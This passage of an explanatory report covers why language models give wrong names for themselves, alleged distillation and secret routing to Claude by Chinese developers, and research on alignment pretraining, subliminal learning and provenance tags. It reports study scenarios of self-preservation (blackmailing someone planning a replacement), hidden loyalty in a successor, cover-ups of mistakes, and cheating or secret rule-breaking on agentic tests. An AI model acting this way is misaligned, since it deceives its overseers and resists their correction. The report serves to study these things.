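STEMMA used questions designed to produce errors, so its rates are little evidence of how often ordinary users get a wrong name. Krishna and Jain also checked a sample and found that the judging model had inconsistently separated direct from indirect claims, which makes the strict rates less certain. They call their results correlative.

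### Where a wrong name could come from

The simplest explanation is that the training data includes transcripts of AI assistants from the web. If most of those assistants call themselves ChatGPT, then ChatGPT is the most probable name for the assistant in any similar chat. According to the March survey, nearly all early models gave that name, because their training data contained little other evidence of what an AI assistant was.

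iFlytek, a Chinese speech-technology company, offered a similar defense when its Spark model appeared to confirm that OpenAI had developed it. As Li and colleagues report, iFlytek denied that Spark was a rebranded ChatGPT and blamed widely used datasets that contain OpenAI links. An accused company has an interest in that explanation, but the effect of language supports its general form. In the August survey, Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. In March, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one Chinese question as ChatGPT and another as DeepSeek. Assistants in Chinese text are more likely to be Chinese products, so a model that guesses its name from the surrounding language would tend to make this kind of mistake.

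Web text can't easily explain why models of the same period name different companies. Kimi K2, its September 2025 update and Kimi K2.5 named Claude in about 95% to 100% of their wrong answers, while Nvidia's Nemotron models mostly named Qwen or ChatGPT. The developers can all crawl the same web, so either they selected different text from it or they added different text of their own.

Weak identity training is a second cause, and it works together with the others. A model can learn a wrong name from transcripts, and post-training may then fail to replace it. Post-training may have partly succeeded with the Qwen2.5 models, which never gave a wrong name in Chinese but often did in Korean, Russian and Spanish. Perhaps Alibaba taught them their name mostly in Chinese and the training did not transfer to other languages, although only Alibaba's training records could confirm that.

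Newer versions of the same model also make fewer mistakes. The strict rate in Krishna and Jain's test fell from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest stronger identity training as a possible reason.

The pattern of wrong names can help show whether a model has learned another model's identity or has not learned any. A model called Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers in the August survey, but it used more than a dozen names, and the most frequent made up less than half of them, which looks like guessing. Kimi's consistent use of the name Claude suggests that something in its training data pointed to Claude specifically.

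Deliberate distillation could have that effect in two ways. The collected transcripts might contain Claude's name, which the student model then learns directly. Or they might contain only Claude's style, and the student might infer the name from other training data that connects that style with Claude. This could happen even if the developer deleted every mention of the name from the transcripts.

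Comparing a model before and after post-training can narrow down the source of a wrong name. If the base model already predicts "Claude" when given the opening of a chat with an unnamed assistant, the association came from pretraining or midtraining. If the name appears only in the finished assistant, post-training introduced it or brought it out. Neither result would show how the developer obtained the text, which would require searching the training data. This is possible for OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data. OLMo's assistant versions call themselves ChatGPT about as consistently as Kimi calls itself Claude, so they would be good candidates for tracing a wrong name to the documents it came from.

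The wording of a question can also lead a model to give the wrong name. Li and colleagues describe a Chinese conversation in which a user asked Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, whether Baidu had developed it. Bard said yes, then denied that Google had developed it, and repeated both claims when the user switched to English. The first false answer became evidence in the conversation that Baidu had made the chatbot, and each later answer added to that evidence.

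Models are more likely to accept some suggested names than others. In the August survey, the tester also asked models "Are you X?" about ten real assistants, skipping each model's own family, and about three invented ones. Models most readily agreed that they were Qwen, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none agreed that they were Mistral or Llama. The models must have learned to associate some names with themselves more than others, because a general tendency to say yes would not produce such large differences.

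Most chat services put a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions from the developer or the service, before the user's first message. It can give the model a correct name, a false one or the name of a product. In a forum thread about Google's programming tool Antigravity, *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a user complained that Claude Opus had named a different Claude model. Someone replied that models often guess their version unless the system prompt includes it, and that the same question had produced "I'm Antigravity" in their own setup.

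Both large surveys therefore left out services that appeared to add hidden text. In March, this excluded 25 models, including MiniMax's M1 through M2.5, because every available provider added some. Krishna and Jain used the same intermediary, OpenRouter, but report no such screening. MiniMax-M2.5, which had the highest rate in their study, may therefore have received instructions that Krishna and Jain could not see. A hidden prompt giving the model's official name would have lowered its rate, and one giving another product's name could have raised it.

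Even without hidden text, the service used to access a model can affect how often it gives a wrong name. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often through Google's Vertex cloud than through Anthropic's interface, while the rate through Amazon's cloud matched the rate through Anthropic's. If all three services ran the same model, its training can't explain the difference.

Finally, the user may be talking to another model. A service can secretly forward a question to Claude and display the answer as its own. If that answer is "I am Claude", the model has identified itself correctly and the service has mislabelled it. If a model's weights can be downloaded, researchers can rule out this cause by running the model on their own computers. For a closed service, they could use Li and colleagues' output comparison. It tests whether two services run the same model, so it suits this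 problem better than it suits distillation. But the comparison could miss a service that forwards only some requests, because the researchers' requests might not be among them.

### Anthropic's allegations of distillation and secret routing

Accusations of distillation against Chinese developers do not depend on what their models call themselves. On February 23, 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three had used resellers to get around this.

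Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by other firms. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If accurate, these records are much stronger evidence than a model giving the wrong name, because accidental contamination from the web would not produce them. But the records are Anthropic's own, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

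In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusations to seven Chinese developers. It gave these counts for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
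| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's count comes to about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot's to about 250,000, although Moonshot's total is higher. The counts also include exchanges used for purposes other than collecting answers. Zhipu, for example, allegedly used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already distilled. Its count comes from June and July, so it can't show what went into a version of GLM that was already calling itself Claude in June. Anthropic gave no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax. It said that SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax had set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations.

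According to the September report, Moonshot also secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and displayed the answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did the same for selected users who reached its models through outside programming tools. Anthropic said that both companies also saved exchanges for training, so the routing would have supplied data for distillation too. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' conversations to Claude only to generate training data and did not show users Claude's answers.

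The accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside business hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that cites Bloomberg. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond.

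The Chinese government has responded more directly to American officials. In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. China rejected the claim and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry also called similar accusations from American security agencies groundless, but the Associated Press reported this the day before Anthropic's September report came out, so the ministry was not responding to that report.

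Some researchers also objected in July that the US government had offered no evidence about Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The September report gave counts of accounts and requests, which partly meets that objection, but outsiders still can't inspect the underlying logs. Anthropic's logs are also more direct evidence of what a company collected than of what it did with the material afterwards.

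The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the routing allegation. The investigation concerns the possible exposure of users' data to an American company and does not confirm that the routing took place.

### Does "I am Claude" show that a model learned from Claude?

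Many people share the assumption in the TechRadar headline that if a model says it is Claude, its developer must have trained it on Claude. Users surveyed by Li and colleagues attributed models' misidentifying themselves to plagiarism, bad training data and design flaws.

The strength of the inference depends on how often models give a wrong name under each explanation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact. Let D mean that the developer deliberately trained the model on Claude's outputs, and let C mean that the model calls itself Claude in a given test. Then

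odds of D after seeing C = odds of D before × P(C | D) / P(C | not D).

The name "Claude" is strong evidence that a model was distilled from Claude only if distilled models give that name much more often than other models do. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of models distilled from Claude would call themselves Claude in the test, and 20% of other models would too. The ratio is then 2, so someone who started with a 50% probability of distillation would raise it to 67%. If the model instead gives its correct name, the ratio is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and the probability falls only to 43%.

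The real percentages are unknown, but there are reasons to think neither is extreme. P(C | not D) is not negligible, because any developer that crawls the web collects some of Claude's conversations. If wrong names reliably revealed distillation, the survey results would also show that Anthropic had distilled Qwen and DeepSeek, and the 2023 case would show that Google had distilled Wenxin. Both are possible, but Gemini-Pro called itself Wenxin in Chinese, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, as the web explanation predicts. Language doesn't account for every case, since a Claude model also called itself DeepSeek-V3 when asked a question in Russian.

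P(C | D) is well below 1 because a developer can remove the name. It can replace "Claude" in its transcripts before training, or teach the finished model a different name. Much of the material may never have contained the name. Anthropic says the campaigns it found mostly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, and an assistant seldom states its name while fixing a program.

Comparing STEMMA's results with Anthropic's allegations gives a rough check on whether wrong names reveal distillation. Anthropic claims that Alibaba used Claude's outputs to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If so, Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus both learned from Claude, but Qwen3.5-Plus gave a direct wrong name in 74% of conversations and Qwen3.6-Plus in only 14%. The rate for Step-3.5-Flash was 66%, although Anthropic did not include its developer, StepFun, among the seven companies it accused. StepFun may have distilled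 Claude without Anthropic noticing, and these rates count every wrong name, including OpenAI's and Google's. Still, sorting the models by these rates would put Step-3.5-Flash with the distilled models and Qwen3.6-Plus with the others.

Some wrong names are more informative than others, and Kimi's are unusually specific. Three versions of the model named Claude almost every time they gave a wrong name, and Kimi K2.5 did so in English, the language in which models make the fewest such mistakes. Ordinary web text is less likely to produce this pattern than to produce a single confused answer in Chinese, so the pattern makes it more likely that Kimi's training data included a substantial amount of Claude's output. Moonshot could have obtained that text by querying Claude, buying transcripts or gathering conversations that users had posted online. Only querying Claude would fit the February allegation,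 but any of the three could lead Kimi to call itself Claude.

A correct name is even less useful for detecting secret routing. A service that forwards questions to Claude can add a system prompt telling Claude to answer as Kimi, much as a model in Antigravity answered with the name of the tool. Users who ask the model its name would then get the one they expect, even though Claude wrote the answer.

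Better estimates of both percentages would require models whose training history is known. Distillation is often open and authorized. DeepSeek, for example, trained smaller models based on Qwen and Llama on the outputs of its R1 model and published the results, as 林 notes. Researchers could count how often these distilled models give their teacher's name, the base model's name or their own. A controlled experiment would train otherwise identical models with and without a teacher's transcripts, vary the amount of identity training, and ask each model who made it. It could also include versions with provenance tags, to test whether the tags prevent the mistake.

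## Where does a model's picture of itself come from, and does it affect behavior?

A model may be able to identify its family but little else about itself. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, through OpenRouter and with no system prompt, which AI model they thought they were. Each model could give several guesses, with a probability for each. The models identified with their families, Claude or ChatGPT, but could not identify their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, in Claude's case) or their version (such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5). Users of ordinary chat interfaces would seldom notice this, because the system prompt contains the missing information.

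Recent models also underestimated their own abilities when Variengien asked them to estimate their scores on the Epoch Capability Index, in which the research organization Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, gave about the same estimate as Haiku 5.5, which belongs to the company's smallest tier.

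Variengien then gave models free access to the web and to programming tools so that they could test their own capabilities, but the models barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from reasoning about dates. A model found where its knowledge ended and assumed that it must be a model released after that. Variengien describes his findings as quick experimental results.

### Why models underestimate themselves

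Variengien finds these results counter-intuitive because developers train current models on millions of very hard tasks, yet the models seem to have no memory of solving them. He suggests that a model's beliefs about itself come more from outside evidence, such as descriptions of earlier leading models in its pretraining text, than from its own behavior. A model that judges itself by those older, weaker models will underestimate its own abilities. Two models trained on similar text will also give similar estimates, as Fable and Haiku did, even if one is far more capable.

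Other causes would produce the same errors. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving a task whether or not the model can describe its own skill, so a model could become much better at programming while its statements about its programming stayed the same. Developers may also train assistants to speak modestly about themselves. And a composite index is hard to estimate without recent values for comparison, so a model could judge its programming correctly and still pick the wrong number.

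If models could observe their own internal workings, they might correct such errors without help from text. Researchers have looked for this ability using concept injection, a method Jack Lindsey first used in late 2025. They add a pattern of activity representing a concept to a model's internal processing, then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated such experiments on a wide range of models and calls the results "fairly messy". He concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection, though outsiders can't properly examine the leading companies' own models, which are the most plausible candidates for having it. For now, a model's training text and prompt are better-supported sources for its self-description than introspection.

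### An assigned name changes judgments

A model's false belief about its own name matters more if it affects what the model does. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested this with 72 experiments and about 41,000 queries to eight models. In their main task, a model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and had to write one of them after each word in a list of strongly positive and strongly negative words. A model with no preference would score 0.5 on average, and one that always paired its own name with the positive words and its rival's name with the negative words would score 1.

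GPT-4o showed a strong preference for itself on its public website, scoring 0.90 against Claude and 0.98 against Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored themselves about as strongly. But when Lehr and colleagues used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which adds no system prompt, the preference vanished, with scores of 0.51 and 0.53. They suspected that the model could no longer identify itself. When asked "Which version of Claude are you?", it answered Claude 2.0.

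They could then assign it an identity with one line in the system prompt:

| Identity in the prompt | GPT's score against Claude | GPT's score against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT (true) | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| The rival model (false) | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, except that when its prompt called it ChatGPT, it became neutral between the two instead of favoring ChatGPT. Models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families showed the same general pattern, as did GPT and Gemini when the comparison involved Kingo, an invented model they could have learned nothing about.

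Lehr and colleagues tested whether the preference arose only because naming a model in the prompt made positive words about that name more likely. They used the prompt "You are not ChatGPT", which contains the same name. It did not produce the preference and often strengthened the preference for the other model. They also considered whether the models were only playing a part to please the user. They argued that telling a model to be neutral and unbiased should then remove the preference, but it did not.

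The second check is less convincing than the first. A model can play a character called ChatGPT and still be bad at following a general request for neutrality, as models often are with other biases. If one line of text can reverse a preference almost completely, the preference belongs to whichever identity the prompt sets up, and it's hard to say how that differs from very thorough role-play. The practical effect is the same either way, and Lehr and colleagues also found the preference in more consequential tasks, when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies.

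The assigned identity can also vary in scale, from a single set of weights to a whole model family. According to *The Artificial Self*, researchers sometimes provoke hostile behavior in simulations by telling an AI that a newer model will soon replace its weights, as if this were death. An AI that identified with its persona or its model family could see the same event as more like growing older. Telling an AI to adopt a different scale of identity changed its actions as much as giving it different goals.

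Many models give the wrong name for themselves, and these results suggest that this mistake could affect their behavior, though neither study tested that risk. A model that wrongly identifies as Claude might favor Claude when it compares products, or continue other habits that it associates with that name. *Who do LLMs self identify as* also raises the possibility that models from different companies that share an identity have more correlated values and failures than their separate makers would suggest.

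### How a statement becomes behavior

In these experiments, the name was in the prompt. Training documents have to influence the model differently, because they are not in the prompt when it answers. Researchers call this process out-of-context learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model absorbing declarative statements during training and applying them in different contexts.

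If many training documents state that AI assistants hide their mistakes from their supervisors, the model gets better at predicting similar documents, which requires it to store the claim in some form. Suppose a prompt later describes the model as an AI assistant that has just deleted the wrong file. Even if the prompt doesn't mention hiding mistakes, the model has to predict what an AI assistant would do next, and the stored claim makes a cover-up more likely, so a description of AI assistants can affect how the model behaves when it writes as one.

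For an idealized predictor, the probability of an action is an average over the characters that the prompt might refer to:

p(action | prompt) = Σ p(character | prompt) × p(action | character, prompt).

A name in the system prompt mainly changes the first factor, by indicating which character is speaking. Documents about how AIs behave can change the second, and post-training can change both. The two may not be separate in a real model.

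A model trained on text that mostly shows AIs deceiving people or resisting shutdown may learn to predict that an AI will act this way, and so do the same when it is used as an assistant. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed this possibility in a 2025 essay as self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that goes against what developers and users want. Turner still calls the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

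### Pretraining on stories of good and bad AIs

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI.

One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For a second, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which was replaced by repeating other documents. Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% of added synthetic documents. In one model's documents, AIs in high-stakes situations took the misaligned action, while in the other's they took the aligned one. Both sets explained why the AI had avoided the alternative, and both included research papers, news articles, textbook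 chapters, science fiction and other genres.

To measure the effect, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. Each question describes a situation an AI faces and offers two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned choice always has some practical appeal, such as more resources or continued operation. Tice and colleagues drew 2,671 questions from articles and similar sources. The synthetic documents covered these same scenarios, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbook material and had no matching documents.

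The table gives the share of misaligned choices. It also includes two models that received about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, instead of 5.5 billion, in an additional stage at the end of base training. The last column shows the models after post-training, with a system prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Material about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
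|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned documents at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned documents at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Memorized answers to familiar scenarios can't fully explain the fall from 45% to 9%, because the rate on the textbook questions also fell, from 40% to 6%. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had little basis for choosing because its training data contained very few examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation, whereas the aligned documents often showed an AI considering a harmful option and rejecting it.

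The rise from 45% to 51% is weaker evidence. Each question had two options and appeared in both orders, so choosing at random or always picking the first option would produce 50%. Tice and colleagues found that the unfiltered base model had the strongest bias toward one position, so its 45% may partly reflect an inability to decide rather than a learned expectation that AIs misbehave. The misaligned documents also made no difference on the textbook questions. The late-training result is more persuasive because 74% is well above chance and the effect extended to the textbook questions.

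The kind of document also mattered. Public-domain novels rewritten to include a steadfast AI companion didn't produce the same improvement, nor did stories about a virtuous entity with a special token for a name. Tice and colleagues think that stories may contain too little information about AI behavior per token, or that the main documents may have worked better because they resembled the test questions. If the resemblance explains the difference, ordinary science fiction may influence models less than the main result suggests. Each condition also had only one training run, which took about 20,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips, so the experiment can't show how much the results would vary by chance.

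### What survived post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This reduced the differences, but the model with aligned documents throughout still chose the misaligned action 25 percentage points less often than the unfiltered one.

Misaligned documents had opposite effects depending on when they entered training. After post-training, models that saw them only in midtraining or at the end were still worse than the unfiltered model, while the model that saw them throughout was better than the unfiltered one (21% against 34%). More text about bad AIs therefore does not always produce a worse assistant. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

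Ordinary training can also reach low rates of misaligned action without these documents. Tice and colleagues gave the same questions and system prompt to OLMo-2 7B, an open model of similar size, and it chose the misaligned action 8% of the time. The comparison is loose because OLMo-2 differs in both pretraining and post-training, but it suggests that part of the documents' advantage came from comparing against relatively weak post-training. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests from users, while their test concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI. The aligned documents also lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks by two to four percentage points.

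The models released by Tice and colleagues could help test Variengien's suggestion directly. If descriptions of earlier AIs shape a model's estimate of its own abilities, the filtered and unfiltered models should rate their abilities differently after identical post-training.

### Predicted answers or a stable self-model

All these percentages come from a single choice between two written options. A critic can object that this measures which answer a model predicts, not whether it has a stable self-model. A model might choose the honest option on a test and still deceive a user in a long conversation, where nothing prompts it to draw on the documents.

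Tice and colleagues accept much of this. They say that their questions measure how a model predicts an "AI assistant" persona will behave, and that their metrics "reflect propensities rather than execution". They are trying to change what they call the "alignment prior", the range of behavior a base model draws on when told to act as a persona. More realistic tests would require tool use and long tasks, which their small models could not handle. They chose to use their compute on many small models so that they could compare more kinds of training data.

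For a base model this is a reasonable answer, because a base model acts only by predicting text, but it does not establish stability. The eight prompt formats that Tice and colleagues averaged over differed only in wording and the order of the options. Their personality tests also suggest the change was fairly narrow. The aligned documents lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly affected broad traits such as extraversion and agreeableness.

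### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, addressed the objection with a more capable model and more realistic tests. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, after standard pretraining. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, leaving out safety training so that it could not hide or amplify the documents' effect.

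On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences among the three models were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three chose the aligned action much more often.

The order did not hold in the chat tests, which included compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behavior, deception in contexts taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone who plans to replace it. On most tests, the two models trained with added documents scored about the same. The model trained on aligned documents did better in the blackmail scenario, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark about long-term concern for human well-being. Both matched or exceeded the model trained without added documents.

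In the agentic tests, a model had to act over several steps. In some, it could break rules secretly, and in others it faced impossible programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. The model trained on aligned documents did best on two of these tests and worst on another, and the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, which may have helped later training regardless of how the AIs in the documents behaved. The study therefore supports Tice and colleagues on predictions close to the training documents but gives little support for a broad change in behavior. It was limited to one type of document at one stage of training, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. Documents about AI tests may also have made the models better at noticing that they were being tested, which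 would raise scores without improving behavior elsewhere.

Other work from 2026 suggests that the kind of document and the training that follows it both matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) midtrained a model on documents discussing the written specification of its intended behavior, then trained it on examples of aligned behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values depending on which specification the documents had discussed. The method also substantially reduced misalignment in agentic tests. OpenAI's experiment had no such examples for its documents to influence. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good behavior directly in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of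 benchmarks, beyond the areas they had trained on. Descriptions of good AIs may therefore be more useful for steering later training than for replacing it.

### Text about AIs and text by AIs

The documents in these experiments were about AIs and were also written by AIs. Tice and colleagues used six models to generate almost 15 million documents, including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and two versions of OLMo. The documents could therefore influence a model trained on them in two ways. One is through what they say about AIs, which could have the same influence if a human wrote it. The other is through whatever the generating model passes on in its writing, regardless of subject.

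The same six models wrote both the aligned and misaligned documents, so content must account for most of the difference in how the two sets affected answers to Tice and colleagues' questions. Authorship is harder to rule out as a cause when a model trained with added documents is compared with one trained without them. In OpenAI's chat tests, for example, even the misaligned documents seemed to help. OpenAI's explanation is that they drew attention to alignment. But models with safety training wrote at least some of those documents, and some of the models' habits may have carried over into the text. Testing human-written documents with the same content would help separate the two explanations.

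The best evidence that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated text is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Experimenters give a teacher model a trait through a system prompt, such as "You love owls," and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student starts from the same base model but never sees the system prompt. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), the student often acquires the preference anyway. It brings up owls when asked about animals, and also in replies on ordinary topics.

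Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation that depends on a shared starting point. A simplified version assumes that the teacher got its trait from a small change Δ in its parameters. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) records how the output responds to each parameter. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

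ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ,

where η is a small positive step size. The part of this change that points in the direction of Δ is proportional to

Δᵀ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ = ‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0.

This quantity is never negative, so copying the teacher on any subject can move the student toward the teacher's trait but not away from it. The argument fails if the two models start from different parameters, because the same numerical change would then have a different effect in each. It applies to the owl experiment only by analogy, since that teacher got its trait from a prompt and not from changed parameters.

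Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting points, which fits this account. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting parameters, data order, corpus, model size and architecture, and found that traits could still pass between base models that differed in these ways, though not always equally well in both directions. A shared base model therefore favors transfer but is not always necessary.

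The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3-4B. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters fixed and training a small set of additions to them. Transfer was strongest when these additions had an intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It did not appear in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found their most reliable results with OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA also explains those results.

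None of these experiments shows that unlabelled AI writing on the web passes hidden traits to new models. Pretraining starts from random parameter values, updates all of them, and mixes text from many models with human writing. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on text generated by another model built from the same base. Screening that text for objectionable content would not remove the risk, since the number sequences contained none.

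Nief and colleagues also found that the trait was tied to the name in the system prompt. They trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, and every training example included a system prompt that called the student Qwen. With that prompt, the trained student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers about favorite animals, compared with 9% before training. Without the prompt, it mentioned them in only 13%. Keeping the LoRA additions on only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the effect, and switching them off only at that word removed most of it.

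## What does a tag do during training?

By adding a provenance tag, developers would deliberately use the effect that Nief and colleagues found with the word "Qwen". The model would learn to associate the patterns of synthetic text with the tag, which developers can leave out when people use the model.

### The loss with a tag

Let t stand for a tag at the top of a document. The training loss becomes

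L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, t),

where the sum runs over the document's own tokens. This is the version with loss masking. Without masking, the loss has an extra term, − log p(t), so the model also learns how often each tag occurs. Even with masking, training adjusts the parameters that process the tag, because every later prediction can depend on it.

Suppose that a quarter of the documents in a corpus are synthetic, and that the phrase "In today's" is equally common in both kinds. In synthetic documents the next word is "fast-paced" 40% of the time, and in human documents 4% of the time. Without a tag or any other clue to the author, the best prediction is

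0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.13.

Neither people nor models use the word at that rate. For whole documents, the same calculation reads

p(x) = Σ p(t) p(x | t),

with the sum running over the possible tags. Untagged training learns the mixture on the left. Tagged training learns the parts on the right, so the model can predict "fast-paced" with a probability of 4% after a human tag and 40% after a synthetic one.

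A model trained without tags can partly separate the two sources from the text. Once "fast-paced" has appeared, the probability that the document is synthetic rises from 25% to 77% (0.10/0.13), and the model's later predictions shift to match. A tag therefore makes the most difference early in a document and in text whose style gives few clues. Tags also let developers control which style the model writes in. Without them, a model writing documents from scratch will write about one in four in the synthetic style, but a human tag at the top should prevent this.

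The improvement in the loss is tiny. For an ideal predictor, the average saving over a whole document equals the mutual information between tag and text, which is how much each reveals about the other. This can't exceed the information in the tag itself:

− 0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.81 bits.

If a 1,000-token document has a loss of 3 bits per token, a perfect tag lowers the total loss by less than 0.03%. The reduction could be somewhat larger for a real model, which may miss clues that an ideal predictor would use. Even so, training loss is a poor measure of a two-valued tag's usefulness, which would have to come from control over the output or from a change in what the model learns from each source.

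The separation is also incomplete, because the same parameters process both kinds of document. Developers want facts learned from synthetic text to remain available after a human tag, but not habits such as the frequent use of "fast-paced". The loss doesn't distinguish facts from habits, so if a fact appears only in synthetic documents, the model could learn to state it only after a synthetic tag. That would be a failure of recall, which is a separate issue from whether a label makes a model less likely to treat a document's claims as true.

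### When the tag is missing

Users will rarely type a provenance tag, so it matters how the model behaves without one. That behavior depends on which training documents lacked tags.

If every training document carried a tag, an untagged prompt is unlike anything the model was trained on, and the training loss does not determine how it will respond. If the developer left the tag off a random tenth of the documents, the model learns to expect the overall mix of human and synthetic text when there is no tag, and the probability it gives "fast-paced" returns to 13%. If only synthetic documents carried tags, a missing tag indicates a human author, and the probability is 4%.

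Tagging only synthetic text seems best for users, but it relies on finding the synthetic text. If a quarter of the synthetic documents escape tagging, they make up about 8% of the untagged text, and the model's prediction for "fast-paced" without a tag rises from 4% to nearly 7%. The model also learns the missed documents' other habits in the untagged condition, which was supposed to be free of them.

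### Marking synthetic text in machine translation

The oldest direct test of marking synthetic text comes from machine translation. A translation system learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages. Human translations are scarce, but text in a single language is plentiful, so developers use it to create more pairs through back-translation. To train an English-to-German system, they take real German sentences, translate them with a German-to-English system, and add the resulting pairs to the training data. Each added pair therefore has a synthetic English sentence and a human-written German one.

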